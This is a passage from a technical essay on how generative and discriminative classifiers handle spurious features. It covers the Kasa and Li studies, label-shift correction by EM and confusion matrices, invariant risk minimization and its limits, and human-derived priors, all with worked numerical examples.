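The perceptron had higher overall and worst-group accuracy than MADE for small, medium and large training sets. Its boundary was nearly straight and followed the core feature, while MADE's was curved and favoured the majority group. As the number of noise features grew, MADE's accuracy fell almost to chance, while the perceptron's fell only slightly. A discriminative transformer also outperformed an autoregressive one.

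Kasa and colleagues attribute this to the generative objective. A generative classifier has to model the spurious feature within each class, so it gives a low likelihood to examples where that feature is missing or reversed. But a low p(x|y) doesn't cause a mistake by itself, because the prediction depends on the ratio of p(x|y) between the classes. If the model were correct, a misleading spurious feature would change that ratio by no more than a factor of 9.

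MADE is misspecified because its outputs are Gaussian. The features in this experiment are independent within each class, so earlier features don't help predict later ones. With unlimited data, the best MADE therefore describes each feature by one Gaussian per class, with equal variances in both, which is exactly LDA. But the spurious feature has two peaks within each class, one for examples where it matches the label and one for exceptions. Its true evidence never exceeds 2.20 nats, whereas with a single Gaussian per class the evidence grows in proportion to the feature's value, without limit. The perceptron, the discriminative network, has almost the same number of parameters as MADE but is well-specified, because it can represent the true posterior.

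This can't be the whole explanation, because the best MADE would have a straight boundary, and the trained model's was curved. The best MADE would also improve as the core feature's variance fell, but the trained model barely changed. Limited data or incomplete training must have added errors. Training stopped when validation accuracy hadn't improved for 50 epochs, possibly before the densities fitted well.

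Such errors would also explain the effect of the noise features. These carry no information about the class, but each adds false evidence if MADE models it slightly differently for each class. If that evidence had a standard deviation of 0.5 nats per feature, the standard deviation of the total over 64 independent features would be 0.5 × √64 = 4 nats. Li and colleagues' noise features had the opposite effect because logistic regression used them to memorise labels, with 1,024 noise features for only 32 examples in the phase diagrams.

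A useful next experiment would be to give MADE a mixture of two Gaussians for each output, so that it could represent the true distribution. With unlimited data, it would then have the same boundary as the perceptron. If it still did worse on the minority group with plentiful data, the cause would be the training. The experiment could also increase the number of noise features from 2 to 1,024 at a fixed sample size, to test whether the ranking reverses as the phase diagrams suggest.

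### Film reviews and online comments

For text, Kasa and colleagues used SST-2, a set of sentences from film reviews labelled positive or negative. They had a language model rewrite the positive sentences mostly in Gen Z slang and the negative ones mostly in Shakespearean English, but assigned the styles at random in the test data. They compared a discriminative classifier, BERT, which reads a whole text at once, with a generative one, GPT-2, which reads from left to right and was given the label before the text.

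GPT-2 had lower worst-group accuracy than BERT at every strength of the correlation. When 90% of the training sentences had the style that went with their label, GPT-2's was close to zero and BERT's was about 27%. Kasa and colleagues give an overall accuracy of about 90% for both, presumably measured on data with the original correlation. With random styles, each of the four groups would contain about a quarter of the sentences, so a classifier that failed completely on one group couldn't exceed about 75%.

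GPT-2 may fail because it counts the style too many times. A sentence's style should provide log 9 = 2.20 nats of evidence, whatever the sentence's length. Once the first few words have revealed the style, the style of later words should add nothing. If the model still counted 0.2 nats for each of 20 later words, it would add 4 nats of false evidence. Naive Bayes overcounts repeated patches of snow in the same way. Chen and colleagues measure how much evidence each part of an image adds for a class, and the same measurement on these sentences would show whether GPT-2 overcounts style.

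On CivilComments, Kasa and colleagues added two "pseudo-generative" classifiers, which learn to model the text but classify by predicting the label directly in a single pass. One is GPT-2 with the label after the text, so it learns to predict every word and then the label. The other is BERT trained to fill in missing words and the label, which is always missing. The table gives worst-group accuracy for networks trained from scratch at three sizes, and for pretrained ones.

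| Classifier | 3.3 million parameters | 30 million | 120 million | Pretrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, predicts only the label | 38.1% | 43.3% | 42.2% | 44.8% |
| GPT-2, label before text | 0% | 27.1% | 36.7% | 32.8% |
| GPT-2, label after text | 3.8% | 52.9% | 54.0% | 40.6% |
| BERT, fills in the label | 0% | 48.3% | 44.2% | 50.0% |

The zeros are not good evidence of a shortcut, because the smallest networks apparently hadn't learned to detect toxicity at all. Both classifiers that scored zero had an average accuracy of 88.6% and a weighted F1 score (a measure that combines precision and recall, averaged over the classes by size) of 0.833. A classifier that called every comment non-toxic would get exactly these scores if 88.6% of the comments were non-toxic. Even the 120-million-parameter GPT-2 with the label first averaged only 90.0% accuracy, so part of its low worst-group score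 may also come from missing toxic comments of every kind.

### Why the studies disagree on CivilComments

Here the two studies contradict each other almost directly. Both teams trained autoregressive networks of similar size from scratch on the same dataset, with the label either before or after the text. Li and colleagues obtained 61.4% accuracy on the worst group with the label first and 35.4% with it last. At 30 million parameters, Kasa and colleagues obtained 27.1% with the label first and 52.9% with it last. Training with either order maximizes the joint likelihood, so the disagreement can't be about whether joint or conditional likelihood is better.

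| | Li and colleagues | Kasa and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Estimators on synthetic data | LDA and logistic regression | Neural networks of equal size |
| Noise features | 1,024 | 2 to 64 |
| Pretraining of text models | None | None, and standard pretrained models |
| Rule for choosing text models | Class-balanced accuracy | Weighted F1 |

The results already conflict for networks trained from scratch, so pretraining isn't the cause. The choice of estimator and the number of noise features can explain the conflict on synthetic data, but not this one. The selection rules are a more plausible explanation. Suppose 88.6% of comments are non-toxic, and the same network can act as either of two classifiers, depending on the threshold for labeling a comment toxic.

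| | Toxic comments found | Non-toxic comments passed | Average accuracy | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 35% | 97.5% | 90.4% | 66.3% |
| Lenient | 60% | 82% | 79.5% | 71.0% |

Selecting by weighted F1 would favor the strict classifier (0.89 against 0.82), while selecting by balanced accuracy would favor the lenient one. The two classifiers' average accuracies are close to those of the generative classifiers in the two studies, 90.0% for Kasa and colleagues' largest and 79.8% for Li and colleagues'. If the worst group consists of toxic comments, the lenient classifier will look more robust even though the network has learned nothing different about demographics. The choice of metric can't explain everything, though, because Li and colleagues' network with the label last was selected the same way and kept an average accuracy of 91.7%.

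The class frequencies may matter as well, and both papers are ambiguous about them. Li and colleagues' general algorithm multiplies p(x|y) by p(y), but they describe their text classifier as comparing only the likelihood of the text. Kasa and colleagues state that they assume equal class frequencies, but their formula adds the log-probability of the label. Including the true frequencies adds log(0.886/0.114) = 2.05 nats in favour of "non-toxic" for every comment, which makes a classifier less likely to label a comment toxic. Chance could contribute too, since Kasa and colleagues used a single random seed for their text models.

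A decisive test would be to train one network in both orders, with several seeds, and plot worst-group accuracy against average accuracy as the threshold for predicting "toxic" varies. If the label-first network's curve were higher, Li and colleagues would be right about this dataset, and if it were lower, Kasa and colleagues would be. If the curves coincided, the two studies would have measured the same trade-off at different points.

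## What further information lets likelihood find the robust model?

Class frequencies, which may explain why the two CivilComments studies differed, are also the easiest thing to correct for when they change. If a learner knows that only the class frequencies have changed, it can estimate the new ones from unlabelled data by maximum likelihood and adjust its decision boundary to match. A change in a spurious feature is harder to handle. The learner can use data from several environments to detect that the feature is unstable, but it still needs an assumption about how the feature will behave in the next environment.

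### Correcting for new class frequencies

As with the pneumonia X-rays, label shift multiplies the posterior odds of every input by the same factor:

new posterior odds = old posterior odds × (new prior odds / old prior odds).

*Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities*, by Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker, gives the example of a case-control study, which recruits equal numbers of people with and without a disease. Suppose such a study evaluates a test with three possible results. Among ill people, 60% get a strong result, 30% a weak one and 10% a negative one. Among healthy people, the figures are 2%, 18% and 80%. A clinic then uses the test on a population in which 10% are ill, so the prior odds of illness fall from 1 to 1/9.

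| Result | Probability of illness in the study | Share of the clinic's patients | Corrected probability of illness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 96.8% | 7.8% | 76.9% |
| Weak | 62.5% | 19.2% | 15.6% |
| Negative | 11.1% | 73.0% | 1.4% |

The correction moves the boundary from between weak and negative to between strong and weak. This raises accuracy at the clinic from 81% to 94% without retraining.

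If the clinic doesn't know that 10% of its patients are ill, it can estimate this from unlabelled test results. The simplest way uses the old classifier's error rates. The classifier flags 90% of ill people and 20% of healthy people as ill. If it flags 27% of the clinic's patients, the true share q satisfies 0.9q + 0.2(1 − q) = 0.27, so q is 10%. With more classes, this becomes a system of linear equations. Their coefficients come from the confusion matrix, which records how often the classifier predicts each class for members of each class. Lipton and colleagues proved that the estimates converge to the true frequencies even if the classifier is biased or inaccurate. Besides label shift, they assumed that the training data contain every class found in the target and that the confusion matrix is invertible. With two classes, the matrix is invertible if the classifier flags ill and healthy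 people at different rates. The closer those rates are, the more the equation magnifies sampling error.

The other way is to choose the class frequencies q(y) that maximize the likelihood of the new inputs. This seems to require a model of p(x|y), but Bayes' rule lets us replace it with the old posterior:

log-likelihood = constant + Σ log [Σ q(y) p(y|x) / p(y)],

where the outer sum runs over the new inputs, the inner one over the classes, and p(y) and p(y|x) come from the source. A discriminative classifier therefore provides everything we need. Unlabelled inputs can't determine a posterior by themselves, but here the labelled source data have already fixed what each class looks like, and only the class frequencies are missing.

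Saerens and his co-authors maximize this likelihood with the expectation-maximization (EM) algorithm. It corrects each patient's probability of illness using the current estimate of q, averages the corrected probabilities to get the next estimate, and repeats. The estimates for the clinic start at the study's 50%, fall to 27.7%, 18.0%, 13.9%, 12.0% and 11.0%, and continue towards 10%. If the source probabilities are exact, the final estimate with 1,000 patients has a standard error of 1.4 percentage points, compared with 2.0 for the confusion-matrix method. The likelihood method is more precise because it distinguishes strong results from weak ones, while the other method only counts how many patients the classifier flags.

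Saerens and colleagues tested both methods with a neural network trained on two equally common classes. These are averages over ten runs.

| True frequency of class 1 | Likelihood estimate | Confusion-matrix estimate | Accuracy, uncorrected | Accuracy, corrected by likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 14.7% | 18.1% | 90.1% | 93.6% |
| 30% | 33.0% | 34.4% | 88.6% | 89.9% |
| 50% | 49.2% | 49.0% | 87.0% | 86.9% |
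| 90% | 85.6% | 80.9% | 88.5% | 91.6% |

Likelihood also provided a test of whether the frequencies had changed. The test detected a change in all ten runs at every frequency tried except 50%. At 50% there was no change, and the test never reported one.

The likelihood method depends on calibration. A classifier is calibrated if, for example, 80% of the inputs to which it gives a probability of 80% belong to the class. If the classifier in the medical example gave weak results a probability of 80% instead of 62.5%, the estimated share of ill patients would be 17% instead of 10%. Alexandari, Kundaje and Shrikumar (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood with Bias-Corrected Calibration is Hard-To-Beat at Label Shift Adaptation*, therefore recalibrated neural networks on held-out source data first. They found that with a suitable recalibration, including a separate adjustment for each class, the likelihood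 method did better than the confusion-matrix methods on handwritten digits, small photographs and eye scans. They also proved that the log-likelihood is concave in the class frequencies, so EM can't get stuck at a local maximum that isn't the global one, as Saerens and his co-authors had feared.

*Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* (2026) still describes the two approaches as the state of the art among methods that only adjust a trained classifier's output. *Bayesian-based Online Label Shift Estimation with Dynamic Dirichlet Priors* (2025) adds a prior over the new class frequencies to the EM calculation and includes a version that handles inputs as they arrive.

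### Does the label cause the input?

Whether label shift is a reasonable assumption depends on whether the input causes the label or the label causes the input. Schölkopf, Janzing and colleagues (2012), in *On Causal and Anticausal Learning*, assume that the mechanism by which a cause produces its effect doesn't depend on how common each cause is. If the input causes the label, p(y|x) describes the mechanism and should stay the same when p(x) changes, which is covariate shift. If the label causes the input, p(x|y) describes the mechanism and should stay the same when p(y) changes, which is label shift. They call this second case anticausal. Handwriting is an example, because a person's intention to write a 7 causes the image. They recommend generative classifiers for anticausal problems.

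A numerical version of their illustration shows why. Suppose a cause y is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 10, and its effect x is y plus noise between −1 and 1. If we observe x = 5, then y lies between 4 and 6, and our best guess is 5. If values of y above 5 stop occurring, the best guess drops to 4.5, even though the rule that produces x from y has not changed.

The causal direction also affects whether unlabelled inputs are useful. If the input causes the label, p(x) contains no information about p(y|x), so semi-supervised learning cannot help. If the label causes the input (the anticausal direction), p(x) is a mixture of the class distributions, and more inputs may help to separate them. Schölkopf and colleagues found support for this in the results of three earlier studies.

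However, they assume that no hidden factor influences both the input and the label. The location of a photograph can affect both the breed of dog in it and the background, so p(x|y) changes when huskies appear on grass instead of snow. A generative classifier has no special protection against this change.

In Coloured MNIST, the input contains both a cause and an effect of the label. The digit's shape determines the label, apart from the random reversals, and the label determines the colour. When the colours reverse, both p(y|x) and p(x|y) change. The label-shift correction would estimate that both labels are still equally common, so it would change nothing and accuracy would stay at 10%.

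### Letting colour's link differ between environments

Pooling Coloured MNIST's two training environments hides the fact that colour matches the label in 80% of images in one and 90% in the other. We can let the model use a separate probability for each environment instead of 85% for both. Let h(c) = −c log c − (1 − c) log(1 − c), the log loss of a clue that matches the label with probability c. The average joint log-likelihood then rises by

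h(0.85) − ½[h(0.80) + h(0.90)] = 0.423 − 0.413 = 0.010 nats per image,

or about 500 nats over 50,000 images. If colour had the same link to the label in both environments, the extra parameter would gain only about half a nat by chance. That is roughly what we would gain by letting shape's link differ, since shape matches the label 75% of the time in both. Likelihood can therefore tell the stable clue from the unstable one, and a few hundred images are enough to do it.

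But likelihood still doesn't favour dropping colour. With a separate link between colour and label for each environment, a classifier that uses both shape and colour has an average log loss of 0.346 nats, compared with 0.354 for the pooled classifier and 0.562 for shape alone. Knowing which environment an image comes from makes colour more useful for predicting its label.

In a new environment, colour will match the label with some unknown probability c. To classify the first image, the learner averages over its prior for c, and only the prior's mean affects the result. If every value of c is equally likely, the mean is 0.5, so colour provides no evidence. The learner then classifies by shape, with a test accuracy of 75%. The learner could instead assume that c will resemble the two values it has seen. A beta distribution, a standard choice for probabilities, would describe those values well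 with a mean of 0.85 and a standard deviation of 0.05. With this prior, the learner would get the same classifier as the pooled one, which has a test accuracy of 10%.

The training data barely distinguish these priors. The images, however many there are, come from only two environments, so they provide only two observations of how c varies. The log-likelihood of the observed pair is about 3 nats higher under the beta prior than under the uniform prior, but we chose the beta prior to fit that pair.

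The learner can have some information about c and still prefer shape. Colour overrides shape only if the mean of c is above 0.75. Suppose the learner thinks that with probability w the new environment will be unlike the old ones, so that c could be anything, and that otherwise the beta prior applies. The mean is then 0.85 − 0.35w, which is below 0.75 when w is greater than 0.29, so a learner that sees about a three in ten chance of the pattern breaking should follow shape.

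Unlabelled images from the new environment are more informative. If shape matches the label with probability s, and the two clues err independently, then shape and colour indicate the same class in a share

sc + (1 − s)(1 − c)

of the images. In the test environment this share is 30%. If s is still 0.75, then c must be 0.10, and the learner can reach 90% accuracy by predicting the opposite of what colour indicates. A sample of 1,000 unlabelled images would give c with a standard error of about three percentage points. However, the same 30% would also result if c were still 0.85 and s had fallen to 0.21. Unlabelled images can't settle which clue has changed. The training environments make colour the likelier one, because its link had already varied while shape's had not, but this too is an assumption about the new environment.

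*Prediction under Latent Subgroup Shifts with High-Dimensional Observations* (Walker, Gretton and Sahani, 2023) applies likelihood to a more general version of this problem. It assumes that the population consists of hidden subgroups whose frequencies change while everything within each subgroup stays the same. In Coloured MNIST, the subgroups would be the images whose colour matches the label and those whose colour doesn't. The method learns the subgroups from source data that include two extra measurements, then estimates the new frequencies by maximum likelihood from unlabelled target inputs. In a simulation where one subgroup's share fell from 90% to 10%, the method stayed accurate as the number of irrelevant inputs grew, while an earlier method that had to reconstruct the whole input ended up no better than a classifier that didn't adapt.

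### Searching for a stable predictor

Without data from the new environment, a learner can restrict itself to predictors that work the same way in every training environment. In *Causal inference using invariant prediction*, Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015) collect all the models whose predictive accuracy stays the same across environments, and use this set to calculate confidence intervals for causal effects. A model that predicts an outcome from its causes should keep working when we intervene on other variables, so it belongs to the set with high probability.

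Coloured MNIST has four sets of clues to consider. The table gives the lowest log loss a classifier can reach with each set in each environment.

| Clues used | Loss where colour matches 80% | Loss where colour matches 90% | Same predictor is best in both |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.693 | 0.693 | Yes |
| Shape | 0.562 | 0.562 | Yes |
| Colour | 0.500 | 0.325 | No |
| Both | 0.415 | 0.277 | No |

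Invariance alone isn't enough to choose a classifier, because guessing is invariant too. Once the learner has ruled out every predictor that would have to change between environments, only guessing and the shape classifier remain. Maximum likelihood then selects the shape classifier, which is the robust model here.

For photographs, nobody can list the candidate features in advance, and cause-and-effect relationships don't hold between individual pixels. Arjovsky and colleagues also note that the computation needed to search through sets of variables grows exponentially with the number of variables. Their alternative, invariant risk minimization (IRM), learns the features. It searches for a representation of the input for which a single classifier is the best possible in every environment, and among such representations it selects for low training loss.

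Since this is hard to compute exactly, they use a penalty instead. Let R_e(f) be the average log loss in environment e of a predictor whose log-odds are f. The practical version minimizes

Σ over environments [R_e(f) + λ(dR_e(wf)/dw)²],

with the derivative taken at w = 1. Multiplying the log-odds by w makes every prediction more confident or less so. If changing w would lower the loss in some environment, the predictor's confidence is wrong there, and it pays a penalty.

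The pooled classifier for Coloured MNIST is overconfident in the environment where colour matches 80% of the time and underconfident in the other. Its derivatives in the two environments are 0.058 and −0.058, so its penalty, the sum of their squares, is 0.0067. The shape classifier has zero penalty, but its total loss over the two environments is 0.416 nats higher. It therefore has the lower sum of loss and weighted penalty only if the penalty weight λ is greater than about 62.

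Minimizing the loss in the worst training environment wouldn't have the same effect. Arjovsky and his co-authors showed that this amounts to weighting the environments differently, and colour predicts the label better than shape under any weighting of these two environments.

The learner also has to choose λ. If it chooses by accuracy on held-out images from the training environments, it would pick a λ too small for the penalty to remove the preference for colour, because the colour-based boundary is right 85% of the time on those images and the shape-based one 75%. Leaving out a whole environment doesn't help, because colour is still 80% or 90% accurate in whichever one is left out.

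### Why the stable predictor may be the wrong one

A combination of spurious features can look stable if there are too few environments. In *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020) analysed data with Gaussian core features, whose link to the label is fixed, and Gaussian spurious features, whose means vary between environments. They proved that, with linear predictors and unlimited data, IRM finds the best classifier based on the core features if there are more environments than spurious features. Otherwise, it also relies on spurious features.

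An example with two environments and two spurious features illustrates the problem. Every feature has variance 1, and its means in class 0 are the negatives of the class 1 means given below.

| Feature | First environment | Second environment | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Core | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Spurious A | 2 | 1 | −2 |
| Spurious B | 1 | 2 | −1 |
| A + B | 3 | 3 | −3 |

A and B each vary between the training environments, but their sum has the same distribution within each class in both. IRM therefore does not rule out the sum, which alone classifies 98% of the training data correctly, compared with 84% for the core feature. A classifier that combines the core feature with the sum is 99% accurate in training but only about 7% accurate at test. A third environment with spurious means of 2 and 3 would show that the sum is unstable.

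Coloured MNIST satisfies the condition because it has two environments and only one spurious clue. But photographs may contain hundreds of spurious features, and few datasets come from hundreds of environments. Arjovsky and his co-authors proved a theorem that also requires many environments, but they found that two or three were often enough in experiments. In one with three environments and ten spurious features, IRM usually recovered the right weights far more accurately than ordinary training did. Changing the noise level affected all ten features together, which may be why three environments were enough.

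For nonlinear predictors, Rosenfeld and colleagues proved a stronger negative result. Some predictors come very close to minimizing the IRM objective and behave like the ideal classifier on almost all the training data, but act like an ordinarily trained classifier wherever the spurious features differ enough from those in training. If the spurious features' correlation with the label reverses, such a predictor gets almost everything wrong. As with the high-dimensional blind spot described earlier, its faults lie where there are almost no training data. The proof shows that the objective can't exclude such predictors, but it doesn't show that training would find one.

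Experimental results are also disappointing. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* compared methods on seven datasets with several environments each, using three rules for choosing settings, and found that carefully tuned ordinary training did as well as the best published results. It also argued that a method is incomplete without a rule for choosing its settings, and λ in Coloured MNIST is a good reason to agree.

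Later comparisons on the same benchmark gave similar results. In *Probable Domain Generalization via Quantile Risk Minimization* (2022), the average accuracy over five image datasets was 63.3% for ordinary training, 61.6% for IRM and 60.9% for group DRO. Most of IRM's deficit came from one dataset, where it scored 33.9% and ordinary training scored 40.9%. On Coloured MNIST with reversed colours, *Direct-Effect Risk Minimization for Domain Generalization* (2022) reports 21.1% for ordinary training and 21.5% for IRM. The paper's own method reached 59.9%, which shows that the two environments contain usable information, though a classifier using shape alone could reach 75%.

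### Averaging the likelihood over a prior

A Bayesian learner can compare models by their average likelihood instead of their maximum:

p(data|model) = ∫ p(data|θ) p(θ) dθ,

where p(θ) is the prior over the model's parameters. Statisticians usually call this the marginal likelihood too, although it averages over parameters and has nothing to do with p(x). Take the coin that landed heads 7 times in 10. A model with an unknown θ has a higher maximum likelihood than the fair-coin model, 0.00222 against 0.00098. But if every θ is equally likely beforehand, its average likelihood is only 0.00076, because most values of θ fit badly. The average therefore penalizes flexibility that the data don't require.

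Averaging the likelihood over a model's possible parameter values can break some ties in favour of the robust model. Suppose a dog's shape matches the label in all 100 training photographs and the background matches it in 95. One model has a single unknown parameter, the probability that shape matches the label. Another has two such probabilities, one for photographs where shape and background agree and one for those where they disagree. Both models have a maximum likelihood of 1. With uniform priors, their average likelihoods are 1/101 and 1/96 × 1/6 = 1/576, so the average is 5.7 times higher for the model that ignores the background.

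But if the background matches the label in all 100 photographs, a model that uses only the background also has an average likelihood of 1/101. The shape and background models then have the same average likelihood, as well as the same maximum likelihood. Only a prior that treats the two features differently can break this tie.

The average also cannot outweigh a spurious feature that adds information. With 50,000 examples, the penalty for each additional parameter is typically about ½ log 50,000 = 5.4 nats, whereas ignoring colour in Coloured MNIST lowers the log-likelihood by 10,400 nats. Even a strong prior preference for models without colour would make no difference. By contrast, the prior for how colour relates to the label in the next environment completely determined the boundary, because no training images came from that environment.

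The average likelihood is also sensitive to details that hardly affect predictions. Suppose the data determine one weight precisely, at a value near zero. Widening the prior on that weight from a standard deviation of 10 to 1,000 lowers the average likelihood by a factor of about 100, or 4.6 nats on the log scale, but barely changes the fitted classifier. A model can therefore have a lower average likelihood than another and still generalise as well or better.

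### Taking the prior from people

People already have strong opinions about which features matter. Someone who has never seen a husky would still guess that the word refers to the animal and not to the snow. One proposal uses such judgements as the prior. The learner searches for a written description z of how to label the photographs that maximizes

log prior(z) + Σ log p(y|x,z),

where the sum runs over the training examples. People judge how plausible z is, which gives the prior, and predict the labels of photographs after reading it, which gives p(y|x,z). Because they can't read every candidate description or label every photograph, networks learn to imitate both kinds of judgement.

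In the husky example, "a fluffy dog like a wolf" and "white in the lower half of the picture" fit the training labels equally well. If people find the first description a thousand times as plausible, it scores log 1,000 = 6.9 nats higher. People then use that description to label a random sample of the new photographs, including some of huskies on grass, and another network learns from their labels. This network's training examples come from the same distribution as the photographs it has to classify, so there is no distribution shift.

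A preference worth 6.9 nats would not overcome the 10,400 nats favouring colour in Coloured MNIST. People who knew where the new images came from could still help by judging whether red was likely to keep indicating the same class.

The proposal is a direction for research, not a working algorithm, and it has several difficulties:

- Searching through long texts is much harder than adjusting a network's weights, and people recognise many things that they can't describe in words.
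- A network with labels explaining its parts could replace the text, but the labels might be wrong. Someone could mark a snow detector as a husky detector, and the training data would not reveal the mistake.
- It is hard to judge the plausibility of a description that makes thousands of connected claims. AI assistants might help people to do so, but then the result depends on whether the assistants are reliable.

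Even if all of this worked, training on people's answers would only ensure that the final network agrees with them on average. The network could still make serious mistakes on inputs too rare to appear in the sample.
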